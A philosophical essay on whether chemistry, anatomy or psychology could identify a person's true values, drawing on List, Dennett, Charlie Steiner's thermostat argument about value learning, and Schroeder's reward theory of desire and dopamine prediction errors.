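# Which level of description, from chemistry to psychology, could identify a person's true values

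## Levels of description and the idea of true values

Chemists can describe a person as a set of chemical reactions, anatomists as an arrangement of bones, muscles and nerves, and psychologists as somebody with beliefs and desires. In ordinary life, people use something close to the psychologist's vocabulary when they talk about what a friend cares about. These descriptions do not obviously conflict, since all of them can be true of one person at the same time. But they seem to lead to different answers about what a person truly values, and it isn't clear that any one of them should take precedence over the others.

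Anyone who refers to a person's "true values" assumes that there is a single correct answer to what that person values, and that the answer does not depend on how anyone models the person. Whether such an answer exists is disputed.

### One biscuit, three descriptions

When a woman reaches for a biscuit, a chemist could begin an explanation with the falling glucose in her blood and the hormone ghrelin, which her empty stomach has released. Cells in her midbrain release dopamine. A moment later, acetylcholine crosses the gap between nerve and muscle, calcium floods the muscle fibres, and the proteins actin and myosin slide past one another. In this account, the biscuit is only starch, sucrose and fat.

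An anatomist would follow the signal from the motor cortex down the spinal cord and along the nerves of the arm. The deltoid lifts the upper arm, the triceps straightens the elbow, and muscles in the forearm close the fingers.

In psychological terms, she sees the biscuit, believes it is a ginger one, wants something sweet and expects nobody to mind. She may also be ignoring a resolution she made on Monday to eat less sugar.

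On this evidence, someone who thinks chemically might say that she values whatever keeps up her glucose or her dopamine. An anatomical answer sounds stranger, but *EA's brain over body bias and the embodied value problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends one. It attributes values to the body as well as the brain, because the body has thousands of adaptations that the brain is not aware of and cannot articulate. On such a view, her values could include storing fat against a future famine, although she could never report it. But this view also requires the premise that having a function is enough for having a value, which would mean that a heart valve has values too. The psychological description alone already gives two answers, sweetness and the health she had in mind on Monday.

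### What a level is

In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (2022), the philosopher Christian List defines a level of description as a system of concepts and categories for describing or explaining the world. People use the psychological level when they speak of beliefs, desires and other mental states.

One way to define levels starts with every way the woman's kitchen could be, down to the last molecule. A psychologist can group together all the possibilities that no psychological description could tell apart. Moving a single sodium ion in the woman's elbow changes the chemical description but not the psychological one. Formally, a level is an equivalence relation on the set of possibilities, and one level is higher than another when its groups are strictly coarser.

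It follows that levels need not form a single ordered sequence. List's example is biology and geology, which may each sit above physics with neither above the other. Anatomy and psychology look like another such pair. People with the same gross anatomy can have different beliefs, and vice versa, so a description at either level leaves out distinctions made at the other. It is therefore convenient, but probably wrong, to treat chemistry, anatomy and psychology as successive levels.

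The other way to make the definition more precise is to equate a level with a language. A language here is a set of declarative sentences that includes the negation of each, with a rule for which sets of them are consistent. One language reduces to another if a function translates every sentence of the first into an equivalent sentence of the second and preserves the logical relations between them.

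Robertson and Wilson (2024) point out in *Levels of Explanation* that levels in the first sense are easy to produce. Dropping a decimal place from a measurement creates a new level but adds no knowledge. Psychology is worth having because it supports generalisations of its own, such as that hungry people who think there is food nearby tend to go and get it. So a level of description, in the sense that matters for values, is a vocabulary together with the generalisations that people can state in it.

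Philosophers disagree about whether the world itself has levels or only our descriptions of it do. List thinks the success of science at many levels is good evidence that levels are real, since that success would otherwise be a kind of miracle. He quotes the philosopher John Heil, who objects that this infers features of the world from the ways we describe it. The dispute matters less to the question about values than one might expect. If List is right, the chemical and psychological facts about the woman are both real, but that doesn't rank one above the other.

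A different confusion comes from thinking of higher levels as bigger things. In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into six layers (elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms, societies), each composed of things from the layer below and each with its own science. Carl Craver (2015), in *Levels*, objects that the sciences do not correspond to these layers. Cytologists, anatomists and electrophysiologists all study cells, with different tools and questions, while neuroscience alone covers subjects from ions to the behaviour of whole animals. When someone talks about levels, he advises asking what kind of item they are sorting, what puts one item above another, and what puts two at the same level.

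The biscuit example shows why this advice is useful. The woman's triceps is a part of her, but her wish for something sweet is not a larger object that contains the triceps. The anatomist and the psychologist describe the same person, and a person does not belong to a level. Any authority that psychology or chemistry may have over her values therefore cannot come from the size of what it studies.

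### Supervenience and multiple realisation

Many philosophers assume that what the woman wants depends in some way on physical facts, and they state the assumption with the word supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second differs too. List (2019), in *Levels*, a paper that shares its short title with Craver's, traces the idea to G. E. Moore and R. M. Hare, who were writing about moral and non-moral properties, and to Donald Davidson, who applied it to mind and body. If psychological facts supervene on physical ones, then two worlds exactly alike in every physical respect are also alike in what everybody wants. (The comparison is between whole worlds. Some of what a person wants may depend on her surroundings and her past, so an exact copy of her body might not be enough.)

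Let *W* be the set of possible lower-level worlds and *W′* the set of possible higher-level ones. Supervenience is then a function *s* from *W* to *W′* that assigns one higher-level world to each lower-level world and leaves no higher-level world out. The function is often many-to-one, which means that different lower-level arrangements give the same higher-level state. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. For example, the woman also wanted a biscuit yesterday, when her brain chemistry was surely different in some details. List treats multiple realisation as optional, since the definition of supervenience also allows a one-to-one match.

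These ideas do not settle which level fixes a person's values. Suppose the physical facts fix everything about the woman. Then they fix how much dopamine her neurons release, which tissues store the fat, how strongly she wants the biscuit and what she resolved on Monday. They therefore fix every candidate for her true values, but supervenience does not determine which candidate is the right one.

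Multiple realisation supports psychology over chemistry only if we already use psychology to decide which values count as the same. The argument is that a creature with quite different chemistry could value friendship just as a person does, so valuing friendship can hardly be a chemical state. But anyone who argues this way has already judged from their psychology that the two share a value. Someone who believes values are chemical could reply that the two talk and act alike but value different things. That reply sounds perverse, and I suspect most readers will reject it, but multiple realisation does not refute it.

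The reply sounds perverse, but it is the ordinary use of the word "value" that makes it sound so.

 That use may well be the right guide, but then the guide is the usage and not the fact of multiple realisation.

List argues that supervenience does not guarantee that "she values her health" can be translated into an exact chemical equivalent. If there are infinitely many possible lower-level worlds, there are uncountably many sets of such worlds, too many to pair off with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. An ordinary language has only countably many sentences, so almost all sets of worlds have no sentence that picks out exactly those worlds. The set of worlds in which the woman values her health may be one of these.

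The argument shows only that a translation is not guaranteed to exist, which leaves open whether this one does. The sets of worlds that people have words for are hardly a random sample. Neil Dewar, Samuel Fletcher and Laurenz Hudetz have identified conditions under which supervenience implies reducibility. List answers that the most demanding condition, that the two levels together have a description of their own, comes close to assuming the laws linking the levels, which are usually missing. Even a perfect translation would give chemistry no authority, because it would only restate in chemical terms a fact that somebody had already identified in psychological terms.

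### Dennett's three stances

In his essay "True Believers" (summarised in jbkjr, 2021, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the make-up and assumes the system will do what it is designed to do, as most people do with a computer. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires.

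Stances, which are strategies, correspond roughly to levels, which are vocabularies. The chemist's account of the biscuit belongs to the physical stance and the psychologist's to the intentional stance. Anatomy uses both the physical stance, to describe the weight and leverage of a forearm, and the design stance, to say that the triceps is for straightening the elbow.

The intentional stance uses rules of thumb to attribute beliefs and desires. An observer assumes that a person believes the truths that are relevant to her interests and that her experience has made available to her. The observer also assumes that she wants what nearly everybody wants, including survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, as well as whatever she believes is good for her or a means to her other ends. The observer first supposes that she is perfectly rational, then revises downward. With these rules and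 no chemistry, an observer can predict that a hungry woman near a plate of biscuits will probably take one.

Dennett's view of what such predictions reveal falls between realism and interpretationism. Realists hold that a belief is an objective matter inside the believer's head, which a good enough science could find. Interpretationists hold that asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether she has style. Dennett holds that belief is perfectly objective, but that only someone who uses the intentional strategy can discern it, and that the strategy's success is the only test for it. If the same holds for desire, "she wants a biscuit" is true because treating her as wanting one lets us predict what she does.

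That would make a reasonable case for finding values at the psychological level, but it would not yet give a single answer about what they are. Charlie Steiner, who writes about how machines might learn human values, commented on jbkjr's essay that one person can be described from the intentional stance in more than one way, and that the description depends on the environment and on what the observer hopes to get from it. A dietician and a biscuit manufacturer might model the woman differently, and both might predict her well enough for their purposes. Someone who believes in true values can reply that one of the models must predict better than the others across the board. That may be so, but a model that predicts a person well may still be wrong about what she values.

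### Valuing and being valuable

Two uses of the word "value" are easily confused. "She values freedom" describes her, while "freedom is valuable" is a claim about freedom that might be true even if she cared nothing for it. List classes sentences such as "freedom is desirable" as evaluative and leaves open whether they state genuine facts. "She values freedom" is descriptive, even if she is mistaken about freedom.

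In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad ask whether artificial intelligence should follow human preferences. They note that "human preferences" and "human values" are flexible expressions whose meaning people often leave to intuition, and that some human beings are sadists. A sadist prefers that others suffer, but that doesn't make their suffering worth anything. The question about levels concerns what a person values, so even a complete and correct answer for the sadist would not settle whether anyone should help him get what he values.

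Valuing also differs from desire, preference and pleasure, although people confuse them in everyday speech. The woman desires the biscuit when she feels drawn to it. She prefers the ginger one to the plain one if she would choose it given both, and she could have that preference without much wanting either. She feels pleasure if she enjoys eating the biscuit, which she may not if it is stale. People usually keep the word "value" for something a person cares about over time and treats as a reason for acting. In this sense, she may value her health even while she eats the biscuit.

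A sceptic about such distinctions would look instead at what she does. According to *Ethics is not geometry*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the only preferences that anyone can determine without ambiguity are those that people implement, and these are not always the ones their beliefs express. By that standard, taking the biscuit is better evidence of her preferences than Monday's resolution. But reaching for it is consistent with wanting something sweet, wanting to please the host who baked the biscuits, or wanting something to do with her hands. Choosing among these explanations requires considering her beliefs, so the sceptic still needs the psychological vocabulary that the appeal to behaviour was supposed to avoid.

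### The question in two parts

In a 2019 online discussion of how a machine might learn what people value, one participant distinguished two versions of the question about levels. In the first, God has ordained certain values as the true ones, and the task is to find out which pattern He chose. The most natural description of those values could then be at any level, because God could have picked any pattern. In the second, the task is to find good generalisations about how people talk about "our values" in everyday life. One should then be very confident that generalisations with a simple chemical description will be bad ones.

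The first half of this answer uses God as a device. Any authority that fixed a person's values from outside human practice would do as well, and a philosopher can believe in true values without believing that anybody ordained them. The device does show a problem with such an authority. If the ordained pattern were a certain concentration of dopamine, the woman and everyone who has ever known her could be wrong about nearly everything they think she values. Her own testimony would not be evidence of her values unless the authority had also made it reliable.

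The second half depends on the range of things that people say they value. The woman may value her health, her sister's good opinion, and the survival of a language that she doesn't speak. A simple chemical rule, such as that people value whatever raises their dopamine, would have to sort all such cases as speakers do, by what a person says, chooses, defends and regrets. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the two matched. This argument depends on the rule being simple. A chemical description that listed every relevant arrangement of molecules might match ordinary usage far better, if a language could express it at all, but it would be based on that usage. Nor can we be certain that no simple rule exists, because people talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it had a short chemical formula.

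## The argument from changed environments

Charlie Steiner argued that anyone who keeps extending a model of a person to new circumstances will end up with one that has no values in it. His argument, which opened the 2019 discussion contrasting ordained values with everyday generalisations, bears on the hope that we could find a person's true values in whichever model predicts her best across all circumstances.

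### The thermostat

Steiner's example is a thermostat with one temperature sensor, one dial and one output, which turns the furnace on while the sensor reads below the dial's setting. If the dial is set to 20 degrees, a generous observer can take Dennett's intentional stance and treat the thermostat as an agent that wants the house at 20 degrees. In an ordinary house, the observer can then correctly predict, without knowing the wiring, that the furnace will come on when somebody opens a window in January.

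Then somebody blocks the vents that carry warm air upstairs. An agent that wanted the whole house at 20 degrees would try to do something about the vents, but the thermostat just switches the furnace off as soon as the downstairs is warm. It now behaves as if it had only ever wanted the downstairs at 20 degrees. The observer can adopt that model instead, since it fits the ordinary house too, but it will also fail after further changes. Steiner goes almost straight from the vents to the voltages inside the device, so the table below uses a lamp and a battery to fill in the steps between.

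| Environment | What the previous model predicts | What happens | A model that also covers this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary house | (no previous model) | The furnace heats the house to 20 degrees and stops | It wants the house at 20 degrees |
| Somebody blocks the upstairs vents | The thermostat will try to get heat upstairs | The furnace stops when the downstairs reaches 20 degrees | It wants the downstairs at 20 degrees |
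| Somebody puts a hot lamp beside the sensor | The furnace will run while the downstairs is cold | The furnace stays off in a cold room | It wants the sensor at 20 degrees |
| Somebody disconnects the sensor and wires in a battery | The furnace will run while the sensor is cold | The furnace responds to the battery, whatever the temperature | It raises its output when the input voltage is below the dial's voltage |

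Each model in the last column also predicts correctly in the rows above it, so an observer who moves down the table can predict more cases without losing accuracy. The object of the supposed want shrinks from a house to a floor to a sensor, and the last row has no object. One can still say that the thermostat "wants" a high output when the input is low, but Steiner thinks the word adds nothing by then and the observer might as well use physics.

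He considers it a mistake to keep asking which of these things the thermostat really wanted, because the observer already knows all the physical facts. The wants were part of the observer's models, which were useful in some houses and not in others.

### Fruit, Doritos and heroin

Steiner then applies the thermostat argument to himself. Living among his distant ancestors, he would have behaved as if he wanted fresh fruit and vegetables. When given Doritos, he eats those instead, so an observer has to switch to a model in which he wants whatever tastes good. If someone pumped heroin into his brain, he would behave as if he wanted more heroin. Steiner thinks an observer could predict this too, but only by modelling his anatomy and chemistry instead of his tastes.

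The argument has four premises:

1. A model of a person as an agent with wants predicts her well in some environments and badly in others.
2. Observers can repair the model to cover more environments, but each repair makes it more concrete and less like a model of an agent.
3. When a model fails in a new environment, it fails because the environment has changed too much for it, and not because it missed what she truly valued.
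4. People resemble thermostats closely enough for all this to apply to them.

Steiner concludes that no degree of idealisation is the true one. To idealise a person is to leave out some of her real workings in order to treat her simply as an agent pursuing goals, much as a physics teacher leaves out friction. He was writing about value learning, the project of having a machine infer what people value. He therefore argued that programmers can't just tell a computer to assume that humans are agents and work out their values, because that instruction has no single correct result.

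Of the three cases in the human series, only heroin moves the observer to a different level of description. "He wants fresh fruit" and "he wants whatever tastes good" are both psychological descriptions, and the second is arguably simpler. So even if the whole argument succeeds, only the heroin case bears directly on whether anatomy or chemistry could identify a person's values.

A reader of Steiner's later work proposed a milder conclusion, that people's values vary with their environment. A person might prefer apples in the ancestral environment and Doritos in the modern one, and also have preferences about which environment to live in. A machine would then only need to check which environment she is in before choosing her food. Steiner replied that people don't have a coherent set of preferences even within one environment. The example of the woman with the biscuit supports his reply,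 since she wants both the sugar and to keep Monday's resolution while her environment stays the same.

### Where a model stops working

A model's domain of validity is the range of circumstances in which people can rely on it. Newton's mechanics, for example, works very well for cricket balls and badly for particles near the speed of light, but nobody concludes that only slow particles behave according to their true nature. Steiner thinks that "he wants fresh fruit" similarly fails as a model when the person is in front of a bowl of Doritos, and that this failure doesn't mean he has betrayed his true values.

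*Reducing Goodhart*, a later sequence of five posts by Steiner, describes two ways to think about a domain of validity. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once they optimise for it.) The first is to imagine that every model comes with a warning, such as a label on Newton's mechanics against using it above a tenth of the speed of light. The second is to take many models of the same person and treat the region where they broadly agree as the domain of validity.

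Comparing many models suits values better, because two models can predict exactly the same behaviour and still differ on what the person would prefer in some unusual situation. An observer who waited for a failed prediction would never notice the difference. Steiner gives the example of someone who consults ten models of her own taste in food. Nine rate a certain meal at 2 out of 10, and the last rates it at 1,000 out of 10. She may be tempted to try the meal, but the enormous score is a sign that at least one model is being used outside the range where she can trust it.

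To explain how such disagreements arise, Steiner referred his readers to *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (Alexander, 2018), an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander first notes that two qualities, such as grip strength and arm strength, can be strongly correlated even though the person who ranks highest in one rarely ranks highest in the other. He then turns to surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful their lives seem.

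Alexander doesn't conclude that happiness is an empty notion, since everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. He imagines that children learn the word from cases like these. But such cases don't determine whether a child takes the word to mean satisfaction with life or positive emotion. Two people who learned different meanings might agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about happiness and never notice the difference. They would disagree only when comparing, say, a Finn who is satisfied but seldom cheerful with a Costa Rican who is often cheerful but unsatisfied.

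Alexander thinks moral views diverge far more sharply than kinds of strength do, and he illustrates this with the Bay Area's rail map. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter whether a passenger takes the Red Line or the Green Line. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers likewise agree about charity and theft, but if each group pushed its principle to the limit, it would build a world that the other found abominable. He reports the same split in himself. His intuitions favor following all the lines at once, so every extreme destination repels him.

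Alexander's cases add to Steiner's argument. In the Doritos case, new behaviour shows that the old model was inadequate, whereas in Alexander's cases all the behaviour so far fits several interpretations equally well and gives no reason yet to revise any of them.

Guzey, in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, objects that Alexander assumes the correlations he needs. Guzey points out that people often find meaning in fighting great adversity, and quotes a chief executive who describes both crushing stress and a sense of purpose, and a veteran who both hated and loved the war in Vietnam. He suggests that meaning and positive emotion may be negatively correlated, or not correlated at all. He concludes that one could draw the opposite diagram just as plausibly, which would make the argument meaningless. The quotations are anecdotes and can't establish a correlation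 in either direction, but he is right that Alexander's diagrams don't establish one either. If Guzey is right about the correlations, the different interpretations of happiness diverge in ordinary life as well as at the extremes. That would undermine Alexander's idea of a safe middle region where they agree, but it would hardly help someone who hopes for a single correct interpretation.

Alexander says the difficulty arises only for ethical subjectivists like himself, who think morality depends on people's conception of it. An ethical naturalist, he says, can simply do what is actually ethical. His point is about what is valuable, but someone who believes people have true values could say something similar about what a person values. If some fact determines those values, then models that agree in one domain but disagree outside it are competing guesses about that fact.

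### Is heroin an environment?

Blocking the vents leaves the thermostat exactly as it was. Pumping heroin into a person's brain does not leave the person as she was, so the last step of the human series is unlike the case of the vents. A closer parallel would be to pour soup into the thermostat. If it then ran the furnace day and night, nobody would conclude that it had wanted a hot house all along. Someone could say in the same way that heroin damages an agent, and that her behaviour afterwards reveals nothing about her values. (Neuroscientists' evidence that people can feel drawn to a drug without enjoying it would strengthen this objection.)

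Steiner needs to claim only that heroin is one more circumstance in which one model fails and another works. He never claimed that it reveals a person's values. His later sequence suggests how he might defend counting heroin as a circumstance. There he says that anyone who infers values has to choose, among other things, which atoms count as part of the person. Doritos alter the brain too, though less drastically, and so do coffee, grief and a good novel. Separating the influences that leave a person's values intact from the injuries that corrupt them requires a standard of proper working, and people, unlike the thermostat, have no manufacturer to supply one.

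This reply is fair for coffee and grief. It is less convincing for heroin, because some cases can lie well outside a boundary even when the boundary is vague. It is probably better to set the heroin case aside. The remaining cases in the series all stay at the level of psychology, and they give no reason to think that a search for values must extend to chemistry.

### Error, weakness and value

When the observer predicts fruit and the person eats Doritos, Steiner repairs the model by changing what the person wants. Another observer could keep the same want and attribute the choice to error or weakness. The person might value his health but be tired, weak-willed in the afternoon, or unaware of how much salt he is eating. That model predicts the Doritos just as well.

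An observer can explain the thermostat's behavior in the same way, by insisting that it still wants the whole house at 20 degrees but falsely believes that the upstairs is as warm as the downstairs or, when the lamp is on, that the room is warm. Each repair to the model adds a belief, and the model becomes more like a model of an agent as it covers more situations.

This argument is too easy to make about a thermostat to show much, because nobody can tell the device about the vents and see whether its behavior changes. By contrast, an observer can tell a man how much salt is in a packet of Doritos, let him sleep, and ask him the next day whether he regrets eating them. If he knows the facts, is rested, and still eats them without concern, it becomes hard to maintain that he was weak or mistaken. So there is often evidence that distinguishes a person's values from his lapses, and a thermostat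 provides nothing comparable.

Steiner's account partly allows for this. In *Reducing Goodhart*, he calls a preference competent if it belongs to a model that predicts a person well for its size. A man who has only ever received one banana can competently prefer two if that hypothesis explains how he reacts to getting one. Steiner can therefore accept that people have preferences they regularly fail to act on. He adds that competent preferences can conflict, since a craving for bacon and a wish to stay slim may both help predict the same man's behavior.

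In some cases nearly all the good models agree. An observer will predict dolphin trainers much better by supposing that they want a clean pool than one full of rubbish. Steiner calls such preferences one-sided, and in *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of the sequence, he considers them as a replacement for true values. He finds it hard to capture with them everything that people regard as bad behaviour in a machine that is learning from those people. For many everyday values, however, such agreement is about as much as a believer in true values could reasonably ask for. The hard cases are those like the bacon, where several good models of one person support different verdicts.

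### Wider models that keep the agent

Steiner's second premise is that a model becomes less like a model of an agent as its coverage widens. This seems right for thermostats, which are so simple that an observer who wants to predict more has only the circuitry left to study.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that people are like this. It argues that human values have a rational structure that generates some values from others, so an observer can infer a person's values from her other values as well as from her behaviour. An observer who knows that a woman values the survival of a language she doesn't speak can expect her to welcome a plan for a school that teaches it, even if nobody has ever seen her face such a choice. The observer has extended the model to a new situation by adding more of her reasons.

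One participant in the 2019 discussion asked whether anyone who modelled Steiner as a somewhat complicated thermostat would have predicted that he would write an essay comparing humans with thermostats. Similarly, a spectator who can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves can still be confident that he will beat a randomly chosen opponent at chess. This prediction takes little work, because the spectator only has to assume that Kasparov wants to win and knows how.

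Steiner answered that a psychological model could have no part that corresponds to wanting. Several parts that reinforce each other in some contexts and conflict in others might together reproduce everything people say about their wants. He proposed this as a possibility, not as an existing model. Such a model would show that good prediction doesn't require a tidy list of a person's values. But it would still be psychological, so it wouldn't support the claim that a model must describe anatomy, and eventually chemistry, to cover more circumstances. That claim holds for some new circumstances, such as strokes and injections, but probably not for most of the others that people meet.

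### People can ask what they want

A person, unlike a thermostat, can wonder whether she really wants the biscuit. Another participant in the discussion thought this difference answered the whole argument. He quoted an earlier exchange in which someone had remarked that humans care about what they "actually want" because they have additional structure that a simple robot lacks. Wei Dai, who often writes on these questions, had summed this up by saying that our actual values come from our being philosophers, not consequentialists. On this view, a good model of someone's desires must also model her ability to examine them.

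Steiner mostly agreed, with two reservations. First, people who introspect are good at producing words about what they want, but those words fall well short of a utility function, a single numerical ranking of every possible state of the world. Second, the brain has no separate organ of introspection from which an observer could read the answer. Dividing a mind into a part that wants and a part that examines the wants means building another model, which requires further choices by the modeler. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said he uses several models of himself, all of them vague and fallible.

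These reservations show that introspection is fallible, but they don't restore the comparison with the thermostat. A thermostat has no view about whether an observer should interpret it as wanting the house warm or only the downstairs, whereas a person often has a view about how others should interpret her, and may disown a desire that somebody attributes to her. Steiner's later work gives such views a large role. In *Goodhart: Endgame* he says that choosing a model of people should look like learning how they want to be modelled, not like deriving a model from principles that ignore humans. A believer in true values might fairly ask why a model that meets this standard wouldn't be the true one. Steiner would presumably reply that people's wishes about how others model them are also vague and sometimes conflict.

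### Hard to infer, or not there

Steiner opened *Reducing Goodhart* by claiming that people have no true values to compare a machine's guesses against. To support this, he listed decisions that anyone inferring preferences has to make, including which physical system to study, how to resolve inconsistencies, and how to extend the results to new situations. He wrote that there is no privileged way to make these decisions and that different decisions can give very different results.

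A reader replied that the items on this list show only that a correct answer would be hard to find or define, not that one can't exist. This seems logically right. In 1600 astronomers could predict the positions of the planets about equally well with either the earth or the sun at the centre, but there was still a fact about which went round the other. Several models may work tolerably well just because nobody has found the right one yet.

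Steiner answered that he was mostly arguing against a naive framing, in which humans have a utility function and one can grade a machine by comparing its results with that function. This is a much smaller claim, because a person could have true values that don't amount to a utility function, for instance if some of the things she values can't be compared with one another.

Showing that there is no fact about a person's true values would take a different kind of evidence. Readers of Alexander's essay came close to describing it. One argued that his disgust at both extreme destinations must come from somewhere, so he must have a real moral system after all. Another, gjm, replied that an immediate reaction is not yet a considered judgement. He imagined rerunning a person's experience many times, from now until the person answers some difficult moral question. If the answer varied with irrelevant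 details such as mood, one might deny that the person had a real opinion. Nobody can carry out this experiment, but it distinguishes indeterminacy, where no fact settles the question, from ignorance of the fact. Steiner's cases don't make this distinction, because his environments differ in ways that plainly matter to a hungry man, and someone with constant values may behave differently in each.

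The feeling of gradually discovering what one values cannot settle the matter either. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *We Don't Know Our Own Values* points out that people can model the world as though there were a fact about something, and believe they are learning about it, whether or not the fact exists.

Steiner's argument does not establish that people lack true values, but it does support the weaker conclusion that predictive success alone cannot identify them. In most sciences, people choose between rival models by asking which predicts more, over a wider range, and astronomers eventually settled the question of the planets in much this way. But the model that predicts a person most widely might be a complete physical one, which need not mention values. Anyone who stops at a higher level, such as the person's tastes or her concern for her health, needs a reason other than predictive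 success. Perhaps the next level down would describe an injury, or would attribute to her a want that she disowns. Either could be a good reason to stop, but a believer in true values has to defend it separately.

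## Reward circuits and brain chemistry as candidates

There is another reason to look for a person's true values in the brain, even though predictive success won't identify them. Wanting things, enjoying them and learning to pursue them may all have a single cause, a mechanism that neuroscientists can locate. Doctors have seen patients' aims change under drugs and electrodes that act on it. The woman who reached for the biscuit would have this mechanism however anyone modelled her, and it would respond to some things and not to others, which is roughly what a believer in true values hopes to find.

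### Schroeder's reward theory of desire

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder developed this idea in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). The faces are three ways desire shows up in people. Desires move them to act, make them glad or sorry about how things turn out, and open them to learning through reward. Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) describes philosophers as divided over which of these are part of the nature of desire and which only tend to accompany it.

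Most philosophers define desire by action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out the usual theory, on which wanting a mango means being disposed to do whatever you believe will get you one. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) repeats a counterexample by the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man turns on every radio he comes across, although he gets no pleasure from it and can't give a reason. He has the disposition, but it is hard to believe that he wants the radios on. The theory also doesn't easily fit someone who wishes she had never been born, since she can do nothing about it. Schroeder also rejects defining desire by pleasure, partly because a mildly depressed person may take less pleasure in her friends without seeming to care about them any less.

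The remaining candidate is learning. In Schroeder's theory, to desire something for its own sake is for the brain's reward system to treat it as a reward. More precisely, a desire is a capacity to represent something, where the representation contributes to a reward or punishment signal. A reward signal strengthens the dispositions that led to it, and a punishment signal weakens them. Neil Sinhababu, a critic, illustrates this with Braille in the philosophy blog post *Is "desire" a natural kind term?* (2005, as Neil the Ethical Werewolf). Blind readers can feel how the dots in a lift are arranged, while he can't, because understanding each word they wanted to understand reinforced their finer discrimination.

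The dopamine cells that broadcast the reward signal lie in two small areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Schroeder argues that activity there is the normal cause of pleasure and an important cause of movement, so that one structure stands behind all the signs by which people recognise desire. He then reasons as chemists did about water. They found H2O behind the clearness and wetness, and concluded that water is H2O, whether or not it happens to be clear. Similarly, Schroeder takes action and pleasure to be signs of desire, and reward-based learning to be what desire is. (Whether psychological words refer in the way that "water" does is a dispute of its own.)

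This theory could be very useful to someone who believes in true values. A sleeping woman isn't pursuing anything, but her reward system is still organised the same way, so she still desires what she desired at noon. The theory can also account for changes in mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who wants a child to flourish may do less about it when he is sleepy or low, although he does not seem to want it any less. If the desire is a capacity for driving learning, its strength can stay the same while its effects on behaviour vary. An observer could then discount the biscuits the woman eats on a tired afternoon when judging how much her health matters to her.

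This fact may not belong to anatomy. Pober explains that scientists define the reward system by its inputs, its outputs and the calculation that connects them. In mammals, the dopamine circuit performs that calculation. An animal with quite different chemistry could perform it too, and would then have desires. The theory therefore belongs with Dennett's design stance, which concerns what a system's parts are for. Researchers can use anatomy to decide where to look for the reward system in a rat or a woman, but they need the functional description to recognize it.

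### The dopamine signal

Many neuroscientists interpret bursts of dopamine activity as the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If *r* is the reward received and *V* the reward expected, the prediction error *δ* is

*δ = r − V*

After each trial, the animal adds a fraction *α* of the error *δ* to its expectation *V*, so the new expectation is *V + αδ*. Suppose a drink of juice is worth 10 to a monkey and *α* is one half.

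| Trial | Expected (*V*) | Received (*r*) | Error (*δ*) | Expectation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | +10 | 5 |
| Second | 5 | 10 | +5 | 7.5 |
| Third | 7.5 | 10 | +2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many trials | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Experimenter withholds the juice | 10 | 0 | −10 | 5 |

A fuller version of the formula allows for cues that come before the reward. The error at any moment is the current reward, plus the future reward the animal now expects, minus what it expected a moment earlier. If a light always precedes the juice, the light eventually produces an error of 0 + 10 − 0 = 10, and the juice produces an error of 10 + 0 − 10 = 0.

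Pober describes a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues that showed this shift. Monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials they pressed both levers somewhat erratically, and their dopamine cells responded when the juice arrived. In later trials they pressed only the left lever, and the cells responded to the light instead.

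This counts against the simple rule that people value whatever raises their dopamine. By that rule, the trained monkeys would value a blinking light and no longer value the juice, even though they were still working for it. Schroeder's theory does not imply this. Even when the juice causes no surge, it still contributes its 10 to the calculation, and the expectation cancels it out. His theory identifies a desire with the standing capacity to make that contribution, not with any particular burst of dopamine.

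But the formula has two terms, and Schroeder and his later co-author Nomy Arpaly identify desire with only one of them, received reward. Pober considers what this implies in two cases. Marge finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, but she eats some to avoid upsetting her host and loves them. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one and his mouth waters, but he finds it far too sweet. If desire is received reward, then Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the Milky Way.

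One could soften this by supposing that Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken, without knowing that frog legs do. Pober still thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and that Marge came to want frog legs, so he identifies desire with expected reward. His main argument, which does not depend on these examples, is that a desire has to move somebody before she gets what she desires, whereas the brain registers received reward only once she has it. Arpaly and Schroeder had already considered identifying desire with expected reward and rejected it, arguing that an expectation is a prediction, which can be true or false, while a desire is neither.

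The choice affects what counts as an addict's desire. On the interpretation Pober adopts, addicts' reward systems persistently over-predict how much reward the drug will bring. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that this over-prediction is not a desire, so an addict who acts on it isn't acting on what she intrinsically desires. Pober holds that it is the kind of state that constitutes a desire. Both sides agree about the circuit and that it is the natural kind they are looking for, but they disagree about what an addict wants. Their arguments rely on premises such as that desires come before their satisfaction and can't be false, neither of which comes from brain research.

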